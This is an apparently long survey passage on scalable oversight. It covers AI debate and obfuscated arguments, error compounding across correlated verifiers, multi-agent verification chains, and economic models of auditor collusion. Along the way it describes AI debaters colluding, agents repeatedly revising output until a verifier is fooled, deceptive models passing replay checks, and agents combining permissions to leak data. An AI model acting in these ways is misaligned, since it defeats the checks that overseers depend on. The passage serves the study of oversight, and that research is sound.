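In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that if developers already had a perfect superintelligent model, they could use it to supervise all its weaker predecessors, and training would probably go well. Instead, they have to use weaker models to guide stronger ones, and he said nobody knows whether this works.

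### When neither debater can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano repeatedly changed the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to win. For instance, debaters made vague statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, cross-examination saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement, so the opponent can ask that copy what it meant. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this change extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which covers questions whose solutions can be exponentially long.

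No repair stopped a dishonest debater from defending a false answer with a long argument that both sides knew was flawed, even though neither could locate the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. Efficient tests prove that the number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could identify a false claim each time the range was divided further could factor RSA-2048. So the honest debater can reply only that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof that the primality test works.

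Here a judge might notice that one argument resembles a famously hard problem and the other doesn't. The physics arguments offered no such clue. To construct an argument like these, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be strong enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it is true. After many repetitions, the argument rests on many plausible subclaims, some of them false, and the debater doesn't know which ones.

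Random checking would not solve the judge's problem, because a judge who can examine 100 steps out of a million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single false one. Nor can the judge distrust every long argument, because honest arguments are also long. When Barnes and Christiano partly worked out two honest arguments, each had around 30 subclaims with less than half the tree expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on individual subclaims.

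The rules must therefore specify which side loses when neither can point to a flaw. Making the challenger lose lets obfuscated arguments win, while making the proposer lose causes many sound arguments to fail. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate with polynomial-time debaters can be trusted only for questions in the class MA, whose solutions a fast randomised procedure can check. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. They noted that this loss matters in practice because experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Much of a trained model's knowledge may be similarly hard to justify.

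### Writing out every step

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removes the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

Their model represents human judgement as a black box that either debater or the judge may consult. A debate protocol has completeness *c* and soundness *s*, with *c* above one half and *s* below it, if:

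- when the answer is yes, the honest Alice wins with probability at least *c* against every possible Bob;
- when the answer is no, every possible Alice wins with probability at most *s* against the honest Bob.

The dishonest side may have unlimited computing power in both cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a computation that takes *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory. They prove that, if human judgement is consistent, a debate can settle the result with roughly *T* log *T* steps of work by the honest debater and *S* log *T* by the judge. The number of questions put to human judgement stays constant as *T* grows.

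A simplified version shows why honesty no longer takes too much computation. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob runs the same computation, compares the two records and names the first step where they differ. The records agree up to that point, so Alice's error must be in that step, and the judge checks only that one. Bob never has to solve a problem that Alice made up, because the instructions determine what each step should be. In the contract example, a lawyer would read a few sentences however long the contract was.

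Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgement that varies from one occasion to the next, and formalise the main theorem for that case in Lean. They also treat problems where the model must propose a solution and argue for it. The theorems assume that the debaters can predict what a person would say about each step, and that a model can write out its reasoning in enough detail that people could verify all of it, given enough time. Real models may not satisfy these assumptions.

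The second assumption takes a lot of work to satisfy. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in a form an AI can follow but far too long to produce in a form humans can judge. For a coding agent, satisfying the assumption would mean documenting every piece of a change so thoroughly that the documents already answered any plausible criticism. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters could skip nearly all of that work and expand only the disputed part.

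### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate restores the recursion and changes who must find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

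Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 necessary subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the original game, Bob had to name the false subclaim and couldn't. Now he can give every subclaim a probability of 99%. To gain an advantage, Alice must find a subclaim for which 99% is a bad estimate, but she doesn't know where to look either.

A dishonest Bob could try the same trick on a true conclusion, by claiming to be slightly doubtful about everything. The protocol therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly affect the conclusion. If a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, Bob can make it as likely false as true by lowering their average probability from 100% to 99.5%, and Alice can hardly refute a doubt that small. If it needs only 80 of the 100, Bob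 must bring the average below 90%. At least some of his estimates are then badly wrong, and Alice can challenge one if she knows the subclaims are true. In code review, a broad set of tests might provide a stable argument, since no single test has to be conclusive.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues study problems that split up recursively and have human-checkable proofs for both yes and no answers. They prove that an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator if the prover has a stable argument made of solvable subclaims. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. So when stability fails, the protocol rejects true claims instead of accepting false ones, which is the safer error for an overseer.

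The debate theorem guarantees correct answers only on average, meaning for almost all questions drawn from some distribution, whereas Necula and Lee's checker rejects every unsafe filter. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a rare question, even if everything depends on the answer.

The efficient estimator also exists only for a given prover. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so Alice's strategy must be fixed first. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Training would have to approximate that order, with the estimator adapting as the prover changes.

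According to the paper's July 2026 revision, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. The preprint defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given others, while the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers found the error, repaired it and became co-authors.

No one knows how many important questions have stable arguments. In online comments, Irving added that Alice must know how to answer the subclaims correctly, and that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation. The absence of obfuscated arguments in those experiments is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Irving co-authored the protocol but told 80,000 Hours that the field still has no good solution to the problem.

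### Why the debaters must oppose each other

All of these guarantees assume that at least one debater is trying to expose the other's errors. In the definition of doubly-efficient debate, Alice may use any strategy, however dishonest, but Bob is assumed to be honest when the correct answer is no. The theorem does not cover debates in which both depart from the protocol.

In the prime-counting debate, the protection disappears completely if Bob wants Alice to win. She again claims seven primes from 0 to 15, with four in 0–7 and three in 8–15. This time Bob challenges 0–7, where her count is correct, and everything she says afterwards is correct too. The debate ends with the judge confirming that 5 is prime and ruling for Alice. The sums add up and the final check is right, so the judge cannot tell from the exchange that Bob lost on purpose.

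Zero-sum rewards should discourage this, because Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Irving and colleagues add that playing many debates does not change the best strategy, so the agents can't profit by taking turns losing. But the argument applies only to agents that care about the score. Two copies of one model might share some other aim, or share a bias without having any aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about one another's code and act as a single agent, even if their designers set them against each other.

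Opposition matters even more once the models are trained and in use, because under doubly-efficient debate no human judges the outcome at that stage. People trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, which makes Bob the verifier. If Bob never objects, an overseer can't tell whether Alice is reliable or Bob has stopped looking for flaws.

One line of work tries to remove the opponent from debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover doubly-efficient interactive proofs to computations that consult a black box. The prover then has no second model to collude with. But as the contract example shows, a lone prover can hide one bad clause among a thousand unless the protocol restricts the kind of problem or judgement involved, or makes the judge read far more.

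### Whether a flawed judge can be extended upward

Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what else debate would need to give an AI system the right training signal. The training process must explore enough possible behaviour, someone must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the human input must be good. The theorems cannot help with the last requirement, because they define the correct answer as the one that human judgement would support at every step. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of step, even a perfect debate will deliver the wrong answer.

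In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving argued for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference about scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on this problem, signalled strong disagreement.

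Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that human raters make systematic errors that a capable system can learn to predict, so training a system to win their approval also trains it to exploit those errors. Debate can make this worse. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game is right about every number except 15, which the judge believes is prime. Alice claims there are seven primes and arranges her false counts to lead to 15. Bob challenges the half with the false count every time, the debate arrives at 15, and the judge rules for Alice. One mistake in sixteen numbers decides the debate because a strong debater seeks out the judge's mistakes.

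The best reply is that the judge also hears from Bob, who can point out that 15 is 3 × 5, and a reasonable judge will then change their mind. The judge in the holiday example also starts out wrong and improves as the agents speak. Debate can therefore tolerate any error that an honest debater can correct by explanation, and a judge who begins with many false beliefs may still reach the truth. The dangerous errors are those that persist after the best honest explanation. For example, a judge might keep preferring confident answers to careful ones despite repeated warnings about that habit.

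The disagreement depends largely on how common such stubborn errors are, and whether people can find them before a more capable system does. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for questions about ethics, politics or the distant future, where a judge has no simple check like multiplying 3 by 5. It is weakest for code and mathematics, where a dispute often reduces to a step that anyone can run or calculate. Prover-estimator debate helps when judges are imprecise, because a stable argument holds up under many small doubts, but it doesn't help when a judge is confidently wrong in a consistent direction.

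Irving is optimistic about research, but not about the methods now in use. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the plan is to build mathematical models of superhuman systems, and small experiments that reproduce particular obstacles, so that researchers can learn which protocols fail before anyone depends on them. Irving thinks experiments on today's models can't settle the question, partly because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate. Irving also said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a model with superintelligent heuristics. Christiano, who helped to invent debate and later to find its most persistent flaw, is also cautious. According to Patel's summary of a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

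## Theory: how errors add up across layers of verification

None of the methods described so far gives an overseer an error-free verifier for a general-purpose AI agent, so overseers combine several imperfect ones. How much this helps depends on how they connect the verifiers and how often the verifiers fail on the same cases.

### One verifier

Suppose a company is considering 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are bad, meaning they break the company's stated requirement. Its verifier has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate (the share of good systems it rejects) of 10%. The verifier accepts 5 of the bad systems and 810 of the 900 good ones, so 5 of the 815 accepted systems, or about 0.6%, are bad.

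The same calculation is easier to extend in odds. Before verification, the odds that a system is good are 9 to 1. The verifier accepts 90% of good systems and 5% of bad ones, so a good system is 18 times as likely to pass. Multiplying 9 by 18 gives odds of 162 to 1 that an accepted system is good. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a general theory of layered checking on this rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem. A second verifier multiplies the odds again if its errors are independent of the first one's.

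### Links in series

If the company cannot judge the verifier, it may rely on a verification chain. For example, an accreditation body vouches for a laboratory, the laboratory vouches for a test suite, and so on down to the verifier. If the chain has five links that fail independently, and each is valid with probability 0.98, the whole chain is valid with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90.

Whether the failures are independent matters little in this example. Aksu shows that the chain is valid with probability between 0.90 and 0.98, however the failures are related. The lower bound applies when the failures never coincide, so their probabilities add up to 10%, and the upper bound applies when they all coincide, so the chain is as reliable as a single link. Length matters much more. A chain of 20 such links is valid with probability 0.67 if they fail independently, and 0.60 at worst.

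A broken link removes the grounds for trusting the verdict, though it doesn't make the subject system bad. Suppose that a broken chain leaves the company with a verifier that accepts everything. Averaged over intact and broken chains, the company accepts about 833 of the 1,000 systems, and about 14 of those (1.7%) are bad. Nearly 10 of the 14 are accepted because of the broken chain. One faulty link would probably affect every verdict at once, so the company has roughly a 90% chance that 0.6% of its accepted systems are bad and a 10% chance that 10% are, rather than a steady 1.7%.

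### Verifiers in parallel

Two verifiers work in parallel if both examine the subject system and the company uses the system only if both accept it. If each verifier accepts 5% of bad systems and their errors are independent, both accept 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of bad systems.

Now suppose that a fifth of each verifier's false acceptances have a common cause, such as a type of fault that neither can detect. The common cause makes both verifiers accept the same 1% of bad systems. Each verifier also accepts about 4% of bad systems for unrelated reasons, and these errors coincide on about 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of bad systems. In total, about 1.2% of bad systems get past both verifiers, nearly five times as many as if their errors were independent.

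The table extends this to more verifiers. It assumes that false rejections are independent.

| Verifiers that must all accept | Bad systems accepted, if failures are independent | Bad systems accepted, with the common cause | Good systems accepted | Share of accepted systems that are bad, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.61% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% | 81% | 0.16% |
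| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 73% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.00% | 66% | 0.17% |

The second verifier is worth having even with the common cause. The third adds almost nothing, and the fourth makes the accepted group slightly worse. By then every verifier accepts nearly all the remaining bad systems, while each new verifier still rejects a tenth of the good ones.

Verifiers that share evidence can fail for the same reason. Aksu proves that verifiers working from the same evidence cannot together beat the best possible decision from that evidence. If some bad systems produce the same logs as good systems, no number of verifiers can tell them apart from the logs alone.

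### Why separately built verifiers fail together

Verifiers can fail together even when their builders never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this happens with programs that different teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another team's program is more likely to fail on it too.

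Their model gives each input *x* a number θ(*x*), the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails with probability equal to the average of θ. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a given input with probability θ(*x*)², so over all inputs:

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So separately developed programs fail independently, on average, only when all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered that unlikely in most applications.

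To apply this to the company's verifiers, suppose that 90% of bad systems are easy to catch and each verifier accepts 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each verifier accepts 41% of those. The average false acceptance rate is still 5%. But two verifiers both accept 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, of bad systems, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. This happens even though no verifier copies another's work and no single fault defeats them all.

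When the target failure rate is very low, small differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of programs needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input defeats more than 10% of programs. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but takes seventeen in their model. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

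Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the resulting formula:

probability that both fail = (rate for A × rate for B) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance measures how far the same cases are hard for both methods. It can be negative. If a different 10% of bad systems were hard for each of the company's two verifiers, with no overlap, only 0.09% of bad systems would get past both, which is lower than if their errors were independent. A test suite and a model that reads the code might come closer to this than two models reading the same code.

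The company can't work out the covariance from the two error rates. It would need to run both verifiers on the same bad systems and count how often both fail. Improving the verifiers can also change the covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each version of a program more reliable but the versions less diverse. Developers who tune two AI reviewers on the same benchmark may face the same trade-off.

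### A simple verifier that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might reasonably believe its design has no faults.

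For the company, channel A could be a language model that reviews each system and accepts 5% of the bad ones. Channel B could be a small rule-based checker that the company considers 99% likely to be perfect, meaning it never accepts a bad system. The argument has three steps.

1. If B is perfect, no bad system gets through, whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B accepts every bad system that A accepts.
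3. A bad system can therefore get through only if A accepts it and B is imperfect. The probability of this is at most 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%.

The multiplication in the third step is valid because B's design fixes whether it has a fault. A's failure suggests that this case is hard, but the difficulty of one case is not evidence about whether B has a fault. If the company had two complex reviewers, each known only to have a 5% error rate, it could not justify multiplying their error rates.

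The argument depends on a strong meaning of "perfect". Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof of correctness, so an assessor must also rule out a wrong specification and faults like the one in SpecialJ's typing rule. The 1% is a judgement rather than a measured frequency, and a single fault discovered in B would invalidate the claim.

An assessor's doubts about the two channels can also be linked. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the team building both was careless. If it was, A accepts 32% of bad systems and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If the team was careful, A accepts 2% and B is perfect. The averages are still 5% and 1%, but the bound rises from 0.05% to 0.32%.

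Littlewood and Rushby deal with such links by setting aside a probability *C* for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, and assuming that these always cause failure. The bound becomes:

*C* + (1 − *C*) × (failure rate of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

For critical systems with few shared parts, they suggest that one in 100,000 could be a plausible and conservative value for *C*. That value would be hard to defend for a requirement as vague as "does not mislead users". If *C* is 1%, the company's bound is about 1.05%, nearly all of it from *C*.

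### Many attempts against one verifier

An average error rate describes what happens when a typical case meets the verifier once. It can be very misleading if the subject system may try again. If each bad attempt has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one of 50 gets through is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The chance that at least one bad version gets past a single verifier exceeds one half at the fourteenth attempt. A second verifier helps, but less than its error rate suggests. Over 50 attempts, at least one bad version gets past two independent verifiers 12% of the time, and past the pair whose errors have a common cause 44% of the time. An agent that revises its code until every reviewer approves makes repeated attempts of this kind, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

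Real attempts are rarely independent. Fifty rewordings of one fault may all receive the same verdict, and then the chance that at least one is accepted stays at 5%. In the example with hard and easy systems, if all 50 attempts contain the same fault, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studies a training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their scores. It reports that a single verifier's errors were correlated within groups, but its data couldn't separate the effect of faults in the verifier from that of differences in prompt difficulty.

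A subject system that learns from rejections can do much better than 92%. If it discovers which faults belong to the hard 10%, of which the verifier accepts 41%, it needs only five attempts for a 93% chance of success. The overseer could not learn this from the verifier's average error rate or the number of attempts, and would need to know how the verifier performs on the cases the subject system is likely to find.

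The record of rejections is useful evidence, although it is easy to discard. Suppose the company's verifier rejects a system, a revision fixes nothing important, and the verifier then accepts it. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance that the system is bad is about 5.5%, compared with 0.6% for one accepted the first time. After two rejections and an acceptance, the chance is about 36%.

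The possibly perfect checker protects much better against repeated attempts. After 50 attempts the reviewing model provides almost no protection, but if the checker is perfect, it rejects all 50. The chance that any bad version gets past both is therefore at most 1%, no matter how many attempts the subject system makes or how clever they are. This figure leaves out *C*, so a determined search would concentrate on gaps in the specification.

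### When AI verifies AI

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI reviewers that must all accept an answer. Han gives each wrong answer its own probability *a* of passing a verifier. The chance that a wrong answer passes *k* verifiers is then the average of *a*ᵏ over the AI system's wrong answers. Aksu's rule for independent verifiers instead raises the average of *a* to the power *k*, which gives a smaller chance whenever *a* varies between answers.

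The difference grows with each layer because the bad systems that pass one verifier tend to be the ones that are hard to detect. In the hard-and-easy example, hard cases make up 10% of all bad systems but 82% of those that pass the first verifier. A second verifier with the same weaknesses therefore accepts 34% of the bad systems that reach it, and a third accepts 41%, though each would accept only 5% of bad systems that had not already been filtered.

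In Han's main numerical example, half the answers are correct, and a wrong answer has on average a 30% chance of passing each verifier. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, about the same as in the hard-and-easy example. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of the answers accepted after five verifiers would be wrong, but Han's formula gives 4.7%. After ten verifiers, the figures are 0.0006% and 1.8%.

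If some errors always fool the verifier, no number of layers can bring the share of accepted systems that are bad below a certain limit. If 1% of the company's bad systems have such errors, at least one in 901 accepted systems will be bad, even if the verifiers never reject a good one. False rejections can raise this share, as in the table above. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% with five verifiers and falls to 62% with twenty.

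Han's results assume that, once *a* is fixed, each verdict is a separate random draw with that probability. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one model with some randomness in its output, and roughly right for closely related models. It doesn't fit a language model paired with a test suite, because the two verifiers need separate probabilities. Yet Han's main practical advice is to combine different kinds of verifier. The theory explains why adding more verifiers of the same kind helps little, but it can't be used to calculate how much a particular mixture would help. In a simulation, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) combined four verifiers with independently placed blind regions, which cut the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40. Multiplying the sizes of the blind regions would have predicted about 0.24.

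Han also assumes a fixed population of errors. A system that searches for acceptable answers, or trains against the verifier, will produce more errors with a high *a*, so measurements made beforehand will be too optimistic. Han tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the same kind of model, which shows that the estimates work if the theory is right. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, does support one of the assumptions. All six verifiers in the study accepted their own model's errors more readily than other models'.

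When a system can generate a new answer after each rejection, false rejections lower accuracy, because each good answer that the verifier rejects leads to another draw, which may be a bad answer that passes. Han therefore seems to be mistaken in suggesting that false rejections only add time. Aksu's formula for the same procedure correctly includes the false rejection rate. In the company's case, a verifier that never rejected good systems would lower the share of bad ones among those accepted from 0.61% to 0.55%.

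Despite these limits, the theory lets an overseer estimate the correlation by collecting the subject system's own errors and running the verifier twice on each. Finding the errors that always pass is much harder. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error could barely distinguish a case where 10% of errors always pass from one where those errors pass 97% of the time, and separating the two took about 50.

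In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that when firms across an economy use AI to check AI, the share of work that appears verified can hold steady while the work drifts further from what people want. Their model represents shared failures by a single multiplier, which they simply assume is much greater than one. Han's formula suggests that the multiplier should vary with the number of verifiers. In the example above, assuming independence makes no difference with one verifier, but it understates failures by a factor of 20 with five and about 3,000 with ten.

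### Why checking each agent does not check the chain

AI agents increasingly pass work to one another. One might collect sales data, a second analyse it and a third place orders. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) asks whether verifying each agent separately is enough to verify the result. In Zhou's scheme, every agent declares which model it uses. A verifier checks this by replay, rerunning the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the outputs.

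Zhou proves that if one agent can't be checked by replay, verification fails for every agent after it. Suppose an attacker has replaced the first agent's model with one that invents the sales figures. Replay will show that the second agent analysed those figures faithfully and that the third acted faithfully on the analysis, so both pass even though the orders are wrong. Zhou recommends placing models with highly repeatable outputs in the middle of chains and adding a human check or secure hardware wherever replay is impossible.

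The theorem is sound, but it concerns where an output came from, not whether it is correct. A chain can pass every replay and still be unsafe, because a biased or deceptive model that runs as declared will reproduce its own bad output. Conversely, a break in the chain may not matter for safety if, for example, the unverifiable agent supplies proof-carrying code. Zhou's conclusion matters most for outputs such as sales figures, whose correctness later agents can't check.

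Replay also provides only statistical evidence. Zhou calculates that if an agent passes 50 replays, the verifier can be 99% confident that it departs from its declared model on no more than about 9% of inputs. This bound assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the inputs the agent will meet in use, so it would not hold for an agent that could recognise tests. Departures also add up along a chain. If five agents in a chain each depart on 9% of inputs, up to 45% of the chain's results could be affected.

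A group of agents can be unsafe even when a verifier has correctly found each agent safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) both argue this formally. For example, one agent may be able to read customer records but not send messages outside the company, while another can send those messages but not read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Lowering the verifier's error rate would not help, because its verdict on each agent is already right.

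The remedy is to verify the connections as well. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that local checks can guarantee the safety of a whole group if each agent follows a rule and the rules together imply the group's safety requirement. In the example, the first agent's rule might forbid it to pass customer records to any agent that can send messages outside. Someone must still find such rules, prove that they are sufficient, and ensure that they cover every way the agents can communicate.

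## Theory: when a verifier gains by colluding with what it verifies

The calculations so far treat a false acceptance as a mistake. But a verifier may see a fault and accept the system anyway, because it gains by doing so. Economists have studied this problem for decades in companies, tax offices and police forces.

### The owner, the supervisor and the agent

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986. In it, an owner hires an agent to do work and a supervisor to report on the agent. The owner corresponds to the overseer, the agent to the subject system, and the supervisor to the verifier. Kofman and Lawarrée note in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996) that Tirole was the first to study bribes in such a hierarchy.

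The agent knows something the owner doesn't. For example, a highly productive worker who passes for an ordinary one can meet an ordinary target with little effort. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of what the agent knows and can show it to the owner or hide it, but can't forge it. So the agent can offer the supervisor a share of the gain in return for hiding the proof.

Suppose the two of them together gain *G* from a false pass. Someone detects the deal with probability *p*, and they then suffer penalties that add up to *L*. If they care only about average results, collusion pays when:

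*G* > *p* × *L*

The bribe does not appear in the condition because it only moves money from one colluder to the other. If the gain is 100 and the joint penalty is 400, the chance of detection must exceed one in four to deter them.

Only the totals matter, however the penalty is divided. If it is 150 for the supervisor and 250 for the agent, a 20% chance of detection means that the supervisor expects to lose 30 and the agent 50. The supervisor will accept any bribe above 30 and the agent can afford any bribe below 50, so they might settle on 40. If the chance is 30%, the supervisor wants more than 45 but the agent can afford only 25, so they can't agree on a bribe. These figures assume that the pair keep the 100 even when they are caught. If the owner takes it back, a 20% chance of detection is enough to prevent collusion.

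A harsher penalty for the agent's original offence can make collusion harder to deter, because a false pass then saves the agent more, which raises *G*. Only a penalty for colluding itself raises *L*. Suppose 40 of the 100 is a fine that the agent avoids. Doubling the fine raises the gain to 140, and the owner must then detect more than 35% of deals. This is why Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found that maximum deterrence is not desirable, even when auditing costs nothing and punishments have no upper limit.

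Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, modelled an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and found that a higher penalty for corruption may lead to more pollution. One possible reason is that the hope of a bribe gives the inspector a motive to look for pollution, and a higher penalty weakens that motive.

### Paying for reports

The owner can instead reward the supervisor for incriminating evidence. Collusion then fails if the reward plus the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the example, a 15% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 60, so the reward must be at least 40. If nobody else would detect the deal, the reward must be 100, and the owner hands over everything that the report recovers.

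The owner must also pay supervisors who would have reported honestly without a reward. For that reason, Kofman and Lawarrée argue in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) that an owner who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones may do better to tolerate some collusion. With a reward above 100, the agent and supervisor could also stage an offence, report it and split the profit. Any reward gives a supervisor who can fabricate evidence a reason to do so. Many models, including Tirole's, assume that fabrication is impossible.

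The agent may also use threats where bribes fail. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an agent who can retaliate against a monitor for reporting. If the owner acts on every report and on nothing else, any action tells the agent that the monitor reported. The owner can protect the monitor by sometimes acting without a report and sometimes ignoring one, though this wastes some of the information in the reports.

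Competition authorities offer rewards to the colluders themselves. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and so escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. Offering such a reward makes each member fear that another will confess first. It works less well if members can take turns colluding and confessing, and it requires an authority that can check what they confess.

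### A second supervisor

If one supervisor might collude, the owner can add another. Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 paper distinguished internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but never do. The owner can rely on internal audits and send in an external auditor at random. This solution depends on the model's assumption that external auditors are incorruptible.

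Their prisoner's dilemma paper removes that assumption. Two corruptible supervisors examine the same agent at the same time. If their reports disagree, the owner rewards the one with proof and punishes the other. With a gain of 100 the agent can offer each of them at most 50, so let the reward and the penalty both be 60. Each supervisor then has these choices:

| | The other reports honestly | The other lies |
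|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0 | 60 |
| Lie for a bribe of 50 | −10 | 50 |

Honesty is better in both columns, so both supervisors report the truth. The owner then pays no rewards, because the reports never disagree.

The scheme depends on the supervisors being unable to coordinate. Kofman and Lawarrée say that the owner must prevent them from communicating and that repeated encounters make collusion more likely. Supervisors who expect to work together for years can punish each other for reporting honestly.

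It also doubles the cost of supervision. The owner could save money by sending supervisor B only some of the time, after supervisor A has reported. Kofman and Lawarrée found that, within reasonable limits on rewards and penalties, this works only if the owner sometimes tells B about being second and keeps the agent from knowing when. If B knows that A has already taken a bribe, B can earn the reward by exposing A, and so demands a larger bribe than the agent can afford.

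### Paying every link in a verification chain

An owner who distrusts the supervisor might hire someone to monitor the supervisor, then someone to monitor that monitor, and so on. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) proves that payment alone can't keep such a chain honest if each monitor can strike a deal with the person they monitor.

In this model, investigating takes effort and sometimes misses wrongdoing. A monitor who exposes the previous monitor must receive at least as much as the exposed monitor stands to lose, or the two would do better by agreeing to hide the discovery. But a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse without investigating. To prevent that, the penalty for a made-up accusation must be larger still, which requires an even larger reward for the next monitor.

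Suppose monitors who invent accusations get caught 80% of the time. A reward of 100 then requires a penalty of at least 125, so the next reward must be at least 125 too. Ten monitors further along, the reward exceeds 900. If rewards are limited, the payments eventually fall short and some monitor stops investigating honestly. The monitor before that one then has no reason to be honest either, and so on back to the start of the chain.

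The result assumes that monitors have no ethical motives, and Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically without being paid to. A verification chain could also end in something that has no interests, such as a small proof checker whose code the overseer has read.

### Planted violations

Supervisors can also fail by not checking. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman asks how to motivate a monitor whose work nobody else sees. Rahman's 2010 draft gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting.

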